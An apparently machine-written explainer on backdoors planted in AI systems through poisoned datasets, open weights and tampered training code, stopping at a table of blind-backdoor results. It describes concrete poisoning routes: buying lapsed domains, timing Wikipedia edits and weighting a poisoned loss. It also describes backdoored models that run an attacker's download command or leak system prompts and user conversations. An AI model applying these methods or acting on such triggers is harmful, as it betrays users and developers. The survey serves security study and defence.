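# Backdoors and hidden weaknesses planted in AI systems through research, open models and datasets

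## What an embedded vulnerability is and where it can enter

Almost all AI developers build on other people's work. A team takes a training method from a published paper, runs code that strangers wrote, trains on text from the web, starts from weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that another company released, and ships the result with public software packages. Anyone who makes one of these parts can plant a weakness in it that ends up in the finished system. The main form of such a weakness is the backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload.

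Street signs give the standard picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, and taught it through doctored training pictures to read a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. On ordinary pictures the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. Of the stop signs with the yellow square, it read 90.3% as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

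### The definition and its edges

For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy. Call the input x, the output y and the trigger T. Then the model's distribution over outputs is

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

The baseline p_b is the distribution of answers the model gives in normal use, and the target p_t is the distribution the attacker wants. One set of weights holds both. Because the payload is a distribution, it doesn't have to be a fixed string. It can be a behavior such as "write code with a security hole in it", where the output is worded differently for every request. A language model that behaves well until its trigger appears is called a sleeper agent.

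In practice, inputs don't divide cleanly into "T is in x" and "otherwise". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that random fragments of the trigger often set off the payload in their models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger did so about half the time, while another model family was much less susceptible. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes two kinds of input that blur the division: "robust inputs", which contain a near-variant of the trigger that still works, and "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but which the backdoored model answers differently from a clean one. A trigger also doesn't have to be something an attacker adds. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Krčo, Dodd and colleagues built speech models whose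 trigger was one person's ordinary voice, in the main experiment the actor Judi Dench's.

Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor in a model. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In code poisoning, the attacker alters the software that trains or runs the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead edit them directly.

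Data poisoning can also be used more crudely, to lower a model's overall performance. Most poisoning research before 2017 had this aim, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This kind of damage is noticeable. Gu and colleagues cite an attack in which poisoning a tenth of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, and note that any validation set would expose it. Someone planting a backdoor, by contrast, tries to leave normal performance unchanged.

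Models also have flaws that nobody planted. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe the universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a clean model on almost any input, and call it a "ghost" backdoor. Someone planting a backdoor can choose any trigger, but an attacker has to search for a universal patch because its appearance depends on the model. The patch also usually works less often than a planted trigger. The two kinds of flaw are hard to tell apart from the outside. A user who discovers that an odd phrase makes a model misbehave would need to know where the data, code and weights came from before calling it sabotage.

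The idea predates deep learning's success. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) separated "causative" attacks, which tamper with training, from "exploratory" ones, which only probe the finished system. They also distinguished targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and attacks on integrity (harmful input gets through) from attacks on availability (the system becomes useless). A backdoor is a causative, targeted attack on integrity. Geigel (2013) used a compromised dataset and modified code to build a neural network Trojan triggered by a specific input. Research expanded rapidly in 2017, when Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published their attacks within months of each other.

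### Measuring a backdoor

Three metrics measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that produce it.

Suppose a hypothetical coding assistant has a backdoor whose payload is to leave out a password check. A tester gives it 1,000 ordinary tasks and it completes 870 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 87.0%. An otherwise identical model trained without the backdoor completes 874. On 3 of the 1,000 tasks, the assistant leaves out the password check even though the trigger is absent, a false trigger rate of 0.3%. The tester, who knows the trigger, then adds it to 200 more tasks and finds the payload in 184 of them, an attack success rate of 92%. A tester who didn't know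 the trigger would see only the 87.0% accuracy and three failures that look like bugs.

For classifiers, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) computes the success rate only over inputs outside the attacker's target class, because inputs already in that class would get the target label anyway and inflate the score.

Real figures are less tidy than the invented ones. In the speech experiments of Krčo and colleagues, a backdoored version of the transcription model Whisper produced the payload on 90.2% of new recordings of the target speaker and on 1.7% of recordings of other people. The success rate varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The false trigger rate also depended on which clean recordings the tester picked. For a small Qwen audio model, it was 0.3% on a benchmark the attackers had used in training and 26% on one they had not. On that second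 benchmark, the backdoored Whisper's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

Attackers want a backdoored model to behave normally without the trigger, but they sometimes fail. The per-class results in *BadNets* show an example. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1% on average, but from 88.3% to 76.3% for speed-limit signs. A user who compared per-class results with those of an honest model might have noticed the drop, but most users who download a model have no honest version to compare it with.

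A backdoor does not need a high success rate to cause harm either. *Low-ASR Backdoors* observes that researchers have mostly built attacks to maximise this rate and then built defences against those attacks. Krčo and colleagues note that one activation is enough when the payload is a bank transfer, and that a lower rate may help the backdoor stay hidden.

### One model, from paper to deployment

Imagine an insurer, Tarn Mutual, that wants a model to read claims and recommend payments.

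Tarn's engineers start from a paper that describes a way to train on long documents with little compute, and they copy the code published with it. The researchers who published the code could have planted a vulnerability in it, as could anyone whose patch the maintainers accepted or the maintainers of any package it imports. Tarn checks that the code runs and roughly reproduces the paper's headline score. Gao and colleagues rate code poisoning as the attack that requires the least from the attacker, who never has to see the victim's data or model and may still reach the largest number of victims.

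The next place a vulnerability can enter is the dataset. Tarn combines a public collection of web text, a set of questions and answers from a model hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, where people upload models and datasets) and its own old claims, which a contractor's staff labelled. Anyone who can post on a page that a web crawler visits can contribute to this dataset. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, mention Flickr, GitHub and Twitter as places where an attacker could leave a few crafted images, code snippets or sentences. Tarn removes duplicates, checks the format and reads a few hundred rows. Reading the rows offers limited protection, because in "clean-label" poisoning every example has a label that fits its content, so a reviewer finds nothing to object to.

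Training from scratch would cost too much, so Tarn downloads the weights of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download whether or not its data and code are public. The publisher may have planted something in them, or a stranger may have uploaded a doctored copy or broken into the server that hosts the file. Tarn looks at benchmark scores and download counts. If it is careful, it also compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, with the one on the model's page. A match proves only that the file is the one somebody listed. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, and found a model whose listed hash did not match the download. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They guessed that the author had forgotten to update the hash.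 Another 22 entries had no hash.

Then Tarn fine-tunes the model, training the existing weights further on a smaller dataset of its own claims. It rents a training service to do this and adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. A hobbyist posted the adapter for reading scanned forms. Both the service's staff and the hobbyist now have a way to influence the model. Tarn holds back some labelled examples and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches a target, which is the rule Gu and colleagues described for such a customer. A backdoor in the base weights may also remain, since fine-tuning does not reliably remove it.

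During packaging, an engineer converts the weights to another format and bundles them with a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a prompt template and some loading code. The people who wrote the conversion tool and the loading packages can introduce a vulnerability at this point. Tarn checks that the bundle loads and that a handful of prompts give sensible answers. After launch, administrators, and anyone who has stolen their passwords, can swap files on the server. Gao and colleagues also include attacks that flip individual bits of the weights in a running machine's memory, which no earlier inspection of the stored file can catch. At this stage, Tarn monitors uptime, response times and complaints.

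A backdoored part can pass every check in this example because the checks establish only that the part works, and it does. *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, from the Atlantic Council, concludes that access controls and encryption would not properly address poisoned training data, and that backdoors in neural networks need protections beyond traditional IT security. Access controls and encryption don't stop a poisoned example that comes in through the normal channel from someone with permission to supply it.

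### Four attackers

According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy classifies attackers by their goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of the learning process. Access matters most for planted weaknesses.

An outsider who publishes data has the least access and control. This attacker cannot see the model or the rest of the training set, and has no guarantee that anyone will collect the poisoned examples. But collectors do look for new data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives the example of malware samples, which defenders gather for training from web repositories and from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Very little poisoned data may be enough. Chen and colleagues worked with a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images and no knowledge of the model. Five poisoned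 examples created a backdoor triggered by one particular image. Around 50, or one image in 12,000, created a backdoor triggered by a reusable pattern, with a success rate above 90%.

An attacker can earn a project's trust by sending useful patches or dataset corrections until reviewers stop reading them closely, or until the project hands over maintainer rights. This mostly takes patience, and the attacker may never learn who uses the code.

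A publisher of weights controls the entire training run. Gao and colleagues put the success rate of attacks by such a publisher close to 100%, and they note that the attacker can include evading known defences in the training objective. The publisher usually cannot see the customer's private test set or control what the customer does to the model afterwards. A model's popularity does much to offset these limits because, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, many downstream models are built from one upstream model.

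An insider works for the developer or one of its contractors. One compromised member of a data-collection team can alone carry out the poisoning that Chen and colleagues describe, and an insider with access to fine-tuning can do what Krčo and colleagues did. Insiders may also know exactly which tests the model has to pass.

Someone has to supply the trigger later, no matter who plants the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used a pair of reading glasses as one of their triggers, so the attacker has to appear on camera wearing them. Krčo and colleagues removed that step by choosing a trigger that the victim supplies just by talking.

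### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose that Tarn's model has a trigger that turns up in one prompt in ten million, and that Tarn tests it on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the same traffic. The chance that a single prompt lacks the trigger is 1 − 1/10,000,000. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 10,000/10,000,000 = 0.001,

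or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, Tarn would need roughly 30 million test prompts. A service that handles ten million prompts a day, meanwhile, would meet it about once a day.

This assumes, in the tester's favour, that the trigger occurs in natural traffic. If the trigger is a random string known only to the attacker, no number of ordinary prompts will reveal it. It also assumes that the tester would recognise the payload, but a single wrongly approved claim looks like an ordinary mistake.

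Statistical forecasting can somewhat extend what a small test covers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of those probabilities to up to a thousand times as many queries as they ran. In Tarn's case, that would extend the test from 10,000 prompts to ten million at best. But the extrapolation needs some test prompts that come partway to producing the bad behaviour, and there may be none if the backdoor has a sharp trigger.

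The more variations of a trigger work, the more inputs activate the backdoor. The *TrojAI* report sets out this relation formally. The attacker therefore faces a tradeoff, because a trigger that survives bad lighting or a typing error is easier to use but also more likely to activate during testing.

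## Poisoned training data

An outsider who wants to poison a model has to get examples into a dataset that someone else compiles. Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already edit the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could get that far, and found two ways for an outsider with little money to add examples to popular datasets.

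### Getting into the dataset

The first route exists because publishers share some large image collections as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, because storing and redistributing the images themselves would be expensive and legally awkward. Users download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. In the meantime, some site owners let their domain names lapse. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and choose which image appears at each of its listed addresses.

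Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New lists have the same problem. COYO-700M took its publisher nearly a year to compile, so when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

The researchers also tested whether anyone still downloaded from these lists. They bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned an error page to each one. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

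An attacker who buys domains can't change the captions, so they have to pick addresses whose captions already suit their purpose. This restriction turned out to be weak. The team replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the team wanted in 60% of attempts. When the team instead tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

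The second route goes through Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, which for the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever the page contained when the snapshot program reached it. An attacker therefore needs to know when that will be. The program works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict the time t_i for article i from the previous snapshot:

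t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_0 is the start of the new snapshot and t_0,prev the start of the last one. If the program reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about five hours into the next. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Since roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour, a well-timed edit would often still be in place. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in the other languages they examined. They made no edits to check. They also point out that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

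Publishers have only partly closed the first route. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, so that downloaders can discard any that have changed. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most common download tool. But three image datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded them. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed visiting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day so that it could include moderators' reversions. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini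 and colleagues report no change to the procedure.

Wikipedia is a small part of what language models read. In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the attacker instead posts comments under other people's web pages, in bulk and with automated tools. The researchers estimated how many such comments would reach a training set by multiplying three probabilities. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl. When they swapped real comments for poisoned ones in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together,

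0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of pages. This is probably generous to the attacker, because the 3.4% includes every page with a comment system, whether or not its moderators would let a stranger's post stand. Even so, the same method can rule a route out. Text in automated web advertisements never reached the training data at all, because the crawler's plain-text copy of a page leaves it out.

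### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by its share, which implied that large models were safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poison.

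The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight set-ups in total. In each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

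Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a payload of gibberish made of 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had only gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. Harmful answers are harder to measure at that stage because the model has not yet learned to answer questions.

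The researchers measured the attack's effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random text. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. By the end of training, 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

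The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens,

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For this model, that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, 620 times as many as the attack needed. Carlini and colleagues' ceiling for poisoning Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training set, would cover that, but only if one attacker could make hundreds of thousands of precisely timed edits without being banned. Placing 250 documents is far easier. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, it would take comments on roughly 190,000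 pages, which an attacker could post automatically. The gibberish might still be removed before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text first. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes this kind of poison, while about two-thirds of poisoned factual claims survive.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with another payload on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from partway through training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model at its halfway point and continued its training on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into each batch (the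 group of examples that a model processes before it updates its weights). They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. This would not matter in a real attack, because the poisoned documents would be spread thinly through the training data.

The researchers then continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

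Why would the count matter more than the share? A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. More clean text gives the model more to learn, but hardly any of it contradicts what the poisoned documents taught about the trigger. Poison that aims to lower a model's general quality has no such protection. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

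Δ ≈ C ε^a.

Here an attacker achieves less when there is twice as much clean data. A simple argument gives a = 2, because a small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near the best weights for clean data rises with the square of that distance. But the fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this with heavy-tailed data, where much of what there is to learn comes from rare examples.

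### From gibberish to harmful commands

A backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense after a secret phrase is a nuisance, but few attackers would go to much trouble for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate data theft or anything similarly complex, and that their largest model was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues say much the same. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model of web text into an assistant, and they left open whether a more complicated payload needs more poisoned data.

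Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic's fellowship programme, have since tested a payload that would do real damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only that stage. They then put each model through clean post-training until it could carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the program at any time, and so change what runs on the victim's machine without changing the model.

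Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. The other was ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change, stating that the trigger calls for the command. The technical prose worked far better. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the model reads it. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

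The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared even once. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the finished 4-billion-parameter model. With the conversation documents, the rate was 3.2%, and with the rare-character trigger it was 10.5%. The researchers argue that this measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the chance that any single request produces the command is lower. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

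The amount of poison is also much larger than in the gibberish experiments. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to comment on more than 350 million pages to place that many. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish reliably. A harmful action that has to last through post-training seems to need much more poison than gibberish measured straight after pretraining, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from the payload.

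It isn't clear how model size affects a backdoor's survival. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, its success rates in the three sizes were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from smallest to largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15%. The payloads may explain the difference. A bias towards a company has no trigger, so it can show in ordinary answers, and clean conversations give the model many chances to unlearn it. Clean training data would rarely affect a link between one kind of file path and one command. Both teams' models were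 far smaller than commercial ones, so applying either trend to commercial models is extrapolation.

### Fine-tuning and preference data

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has an easier job. These datasets are small and used late in training, and developers often buy them from contractors or collect them from volunteers. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor, but that few people have studied how feasible this is.

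They did study how many poisoned examples such a person would need. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, in which the model complied, they included a clean one in which it refused a harmful request that had no trigger. They mixed these with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. The hundredfold increase in harmless data barely changed the success rate, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, or with a similar-looking phrase, the models still refused. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way when the team fine-tuned it through the company's public service. Souly and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Wan and colleagues (2023) used about 100 poisoned instructions to make a model treat any phrase they chose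 as negative.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor through preference data. To train an assistant, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. A dishonest rater can choose the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger and otherwise choose honestly. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the assistant learns from those scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied such backdoors, and Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for them, also covering methods that train directly on the preferences without a reward model. Both found the attacks feasible, according to Souly and colleagues, who add that such studies usually report the poisoned share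 and don't vary the amount of clean data. These studies therefore don't show whether a fixed number of dishonest ratings would be enough for a dataset of any size.

The trigger can be the length of the input rather than any particular text, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) show in *MetaBackdoor*. Because the order of tokens matters, designers give a language model information about each token's position along with the token itself. The positions reveal how long the input is, and a model can learn to act on that. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models to sort news articles by topic and included poisoned examples in which every article of a certain length contained only ordinary words but had the same wrong label.

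Ninety poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. A clean model would score 25% on the same measure, since a quarter of the articles belong to the target topic. To test whether position was the cause, the researchers took short articles that should not have set off the backdoor and changed only the position numbers, so that the tokens appeared farther apart. The share of articles given the target label rose from 24.2% to 81.7% when the apparent distance was doubled, and to 100% when it was tripled.

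Tarn Mutual, the insurer from the earlier example, would have trouble spotting this. Its contractor could mislabel ninety long claims among thousands. A reviewer searching for odd phrases would find none, but could catch the wrong labels by reading the claims closely.

Backdoors triggered by input length can also leak private information. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. The model also revealed prompts it had not seen in training. The threshold was inexact, and the model leaked the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and 100% at 67. After the researchers fine-tuned it on clean data for an unrelated news task, it still leaked the prompt in about 40% of tests. In another experiment, the backdoor made the model email the user's conversation to the attacker. Nobody had to insert a trigger, because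 the conversation could become long enough through normal use. The model produced a correct leak in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 tokens or more.

Clean data can counteract a length trigger, but not a secret phrase, because ordinary text comes in all lengths and some of it can meet the trigger condition. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean, correctly labelled examples that met the condition, the success rate of a trigger that required one exact length fell from about 97% to 78%. A trigger that accepted any length above a minimum still worked 95% of the time.

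### Traits that the text does not show

In all these attacks, the poisoned examples contain the payload, even if only as a wrong label. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described what they called subliminal learning, in which a dataset passes on a trait that appears nowhere in it. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts it, a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, and not only when asked for its favourite animal.

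The effect has a condition, which is that teacher and student must share a base model. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the two came from different ones. A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter when the teacher is itself a fine-tuned model. Let the student begin at the base weights θ, and let the teacher's weights be θ + δ, where the small change δ contains the trait. For any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, with η the step size. The part of this movement that lies along δ is proportional to

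δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, copying the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst not away from them. If the student starts somewhere else, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and the argument fails. The calculation gives only a direction, and it can't tell anyone how much of the trait the student will pick up.

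Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a student based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B picked up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. The effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes were somewhat larger than in the original study. Researchers dispute how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it in its title to LoRA, a popular way to train an adapter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also trains its students with LoRA, on 10,000 number sequences each.

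The same method can pass on more than a harmless fondness for eagles. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model was trained to count letters in lists of words and then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The researchers report that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted trait was to answer in German when a trigger appeared. Students trained for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples answered in German on an average of 72.0% of triggered prompts in one set of three runs and 76.7% in another. The clean examples were number sequences, and they seem to have helped the attack work. When the researchers replaced all of them with general instruction data, the rate was 0%. They report that diluting poisoned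 data with more clean examples can even strengthen its effect.

An attacker who curates a dataset could try to influence a model by choosing which examples to include, without adding or changing any. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes experiments with logit-linear selection, which picks examples from existing preference datasets. A model scores pairs of answers by how well they fit a hidden instruction, in this case to love owls, and the student model trains only on high-scoring pairs. All the pairs are genuine ones from public collections such as Stack Exchange.

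Subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, which limits outside attackers because they have to know which model the victim will fine-tune. They can often guess this when the victim uses an open-weight model, since many teams build on the same few. Some teams also train these models on text that a related model generated.

### Outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those that held more than ten images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. This is weak evidence that no such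 attack had occurred, because they checked only two datasets, one of them by sample.

Propaganda is a more plausible source of poisoned text, because people already publish it in bulk for other reasons. The most commonly cited case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages. Some observers suspect that its operators publish more for web crawlers than for human readers. If so, this would be data poisoning without a backdoor, since the operators would want a model to repeat the claims to anyone who asks. Graf and colleagues' experiments with company preferences make it believable that training on such text could have this effect, at least in small models.

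A chatbot that repeats one of the network's stories may have learned it in training, or may have just found it online, since many chatbots search the web before they answer. If the story came from a search, the operator can stop the problem the same day by blocking the sites, but a claim learned in training stays in the model's weights even after the sites have gone. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask again with search switched off, and can put the same question to a version of the model whose training data ended before the story appeared. The tester would also need stories that ran nowhere else, because the network mostly republishes other outlets' material, which the model could usually have read elsewhere.

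## Backdoors carried by research code and published methods

A developer who copies tampered code from a published paper can end up with a backdoored model even after checking every training example and training on their own machines. This is possible because the code sets the order of the examples, scores the model's answers and defines the network being trained.

### Poisoned loss code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who can change only one piece of training code. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker knows only the task, the likely kinds of network and roughly what the data look like.

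The attacker changes how the training code computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. Normally, the code runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss by comparing the answers with the labels, and passes the loss to the optimiser, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. By changing the loss, the attacker can change what the model learns.

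The altered code computes this normal loss, ℓ_m, and then does some extra work. It copies the batch and adds the trigger to each copy, for instance by painting a small pattern over a photograph. It gives each copy the label that the attacker wants, runs the model on the copies and computes a second loss, ℓ_m*, which is low when the model gives the attacker's labels. Then it returns a weighted sum of the two:

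ℓ_blind = α₀ ℓ_m + α₁ ℓ_m*.

The optimiser lowers this sum like any other loss, which trains the model on both tasks. The poisoned examples exist only in memory while the program runs, so the dataset on disk stays clean.

The coefficients α₀ and α₁ are a problem for the attacker. If α₁ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, normal accuracy suffers and the user may notice. The right values depend on the data and the network, which the attacker can't see, and the attacker can't correct a bad guess after releasing the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code choose the coefficients during training, with a method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It computes the gradient of each loss, g₀ and g₁ (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and picks coefficients that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

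‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖².

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor gradient is three times as long as the main one. With equal coefficients, a small training step would reduce the backdoor loss nine times as fast as the main loss. The algorithm instead minimises α₀² + 9(1 − α₀)², which gives α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1. Both losses then fall at the same rate.

The researchers tried the attack on several tasks. In the table, each pair of figures compares a clean model with a backdoored one.

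| Normal task | Trigger | Payload | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Pattern of nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects in photographs | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects in photographs | A toy figure in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
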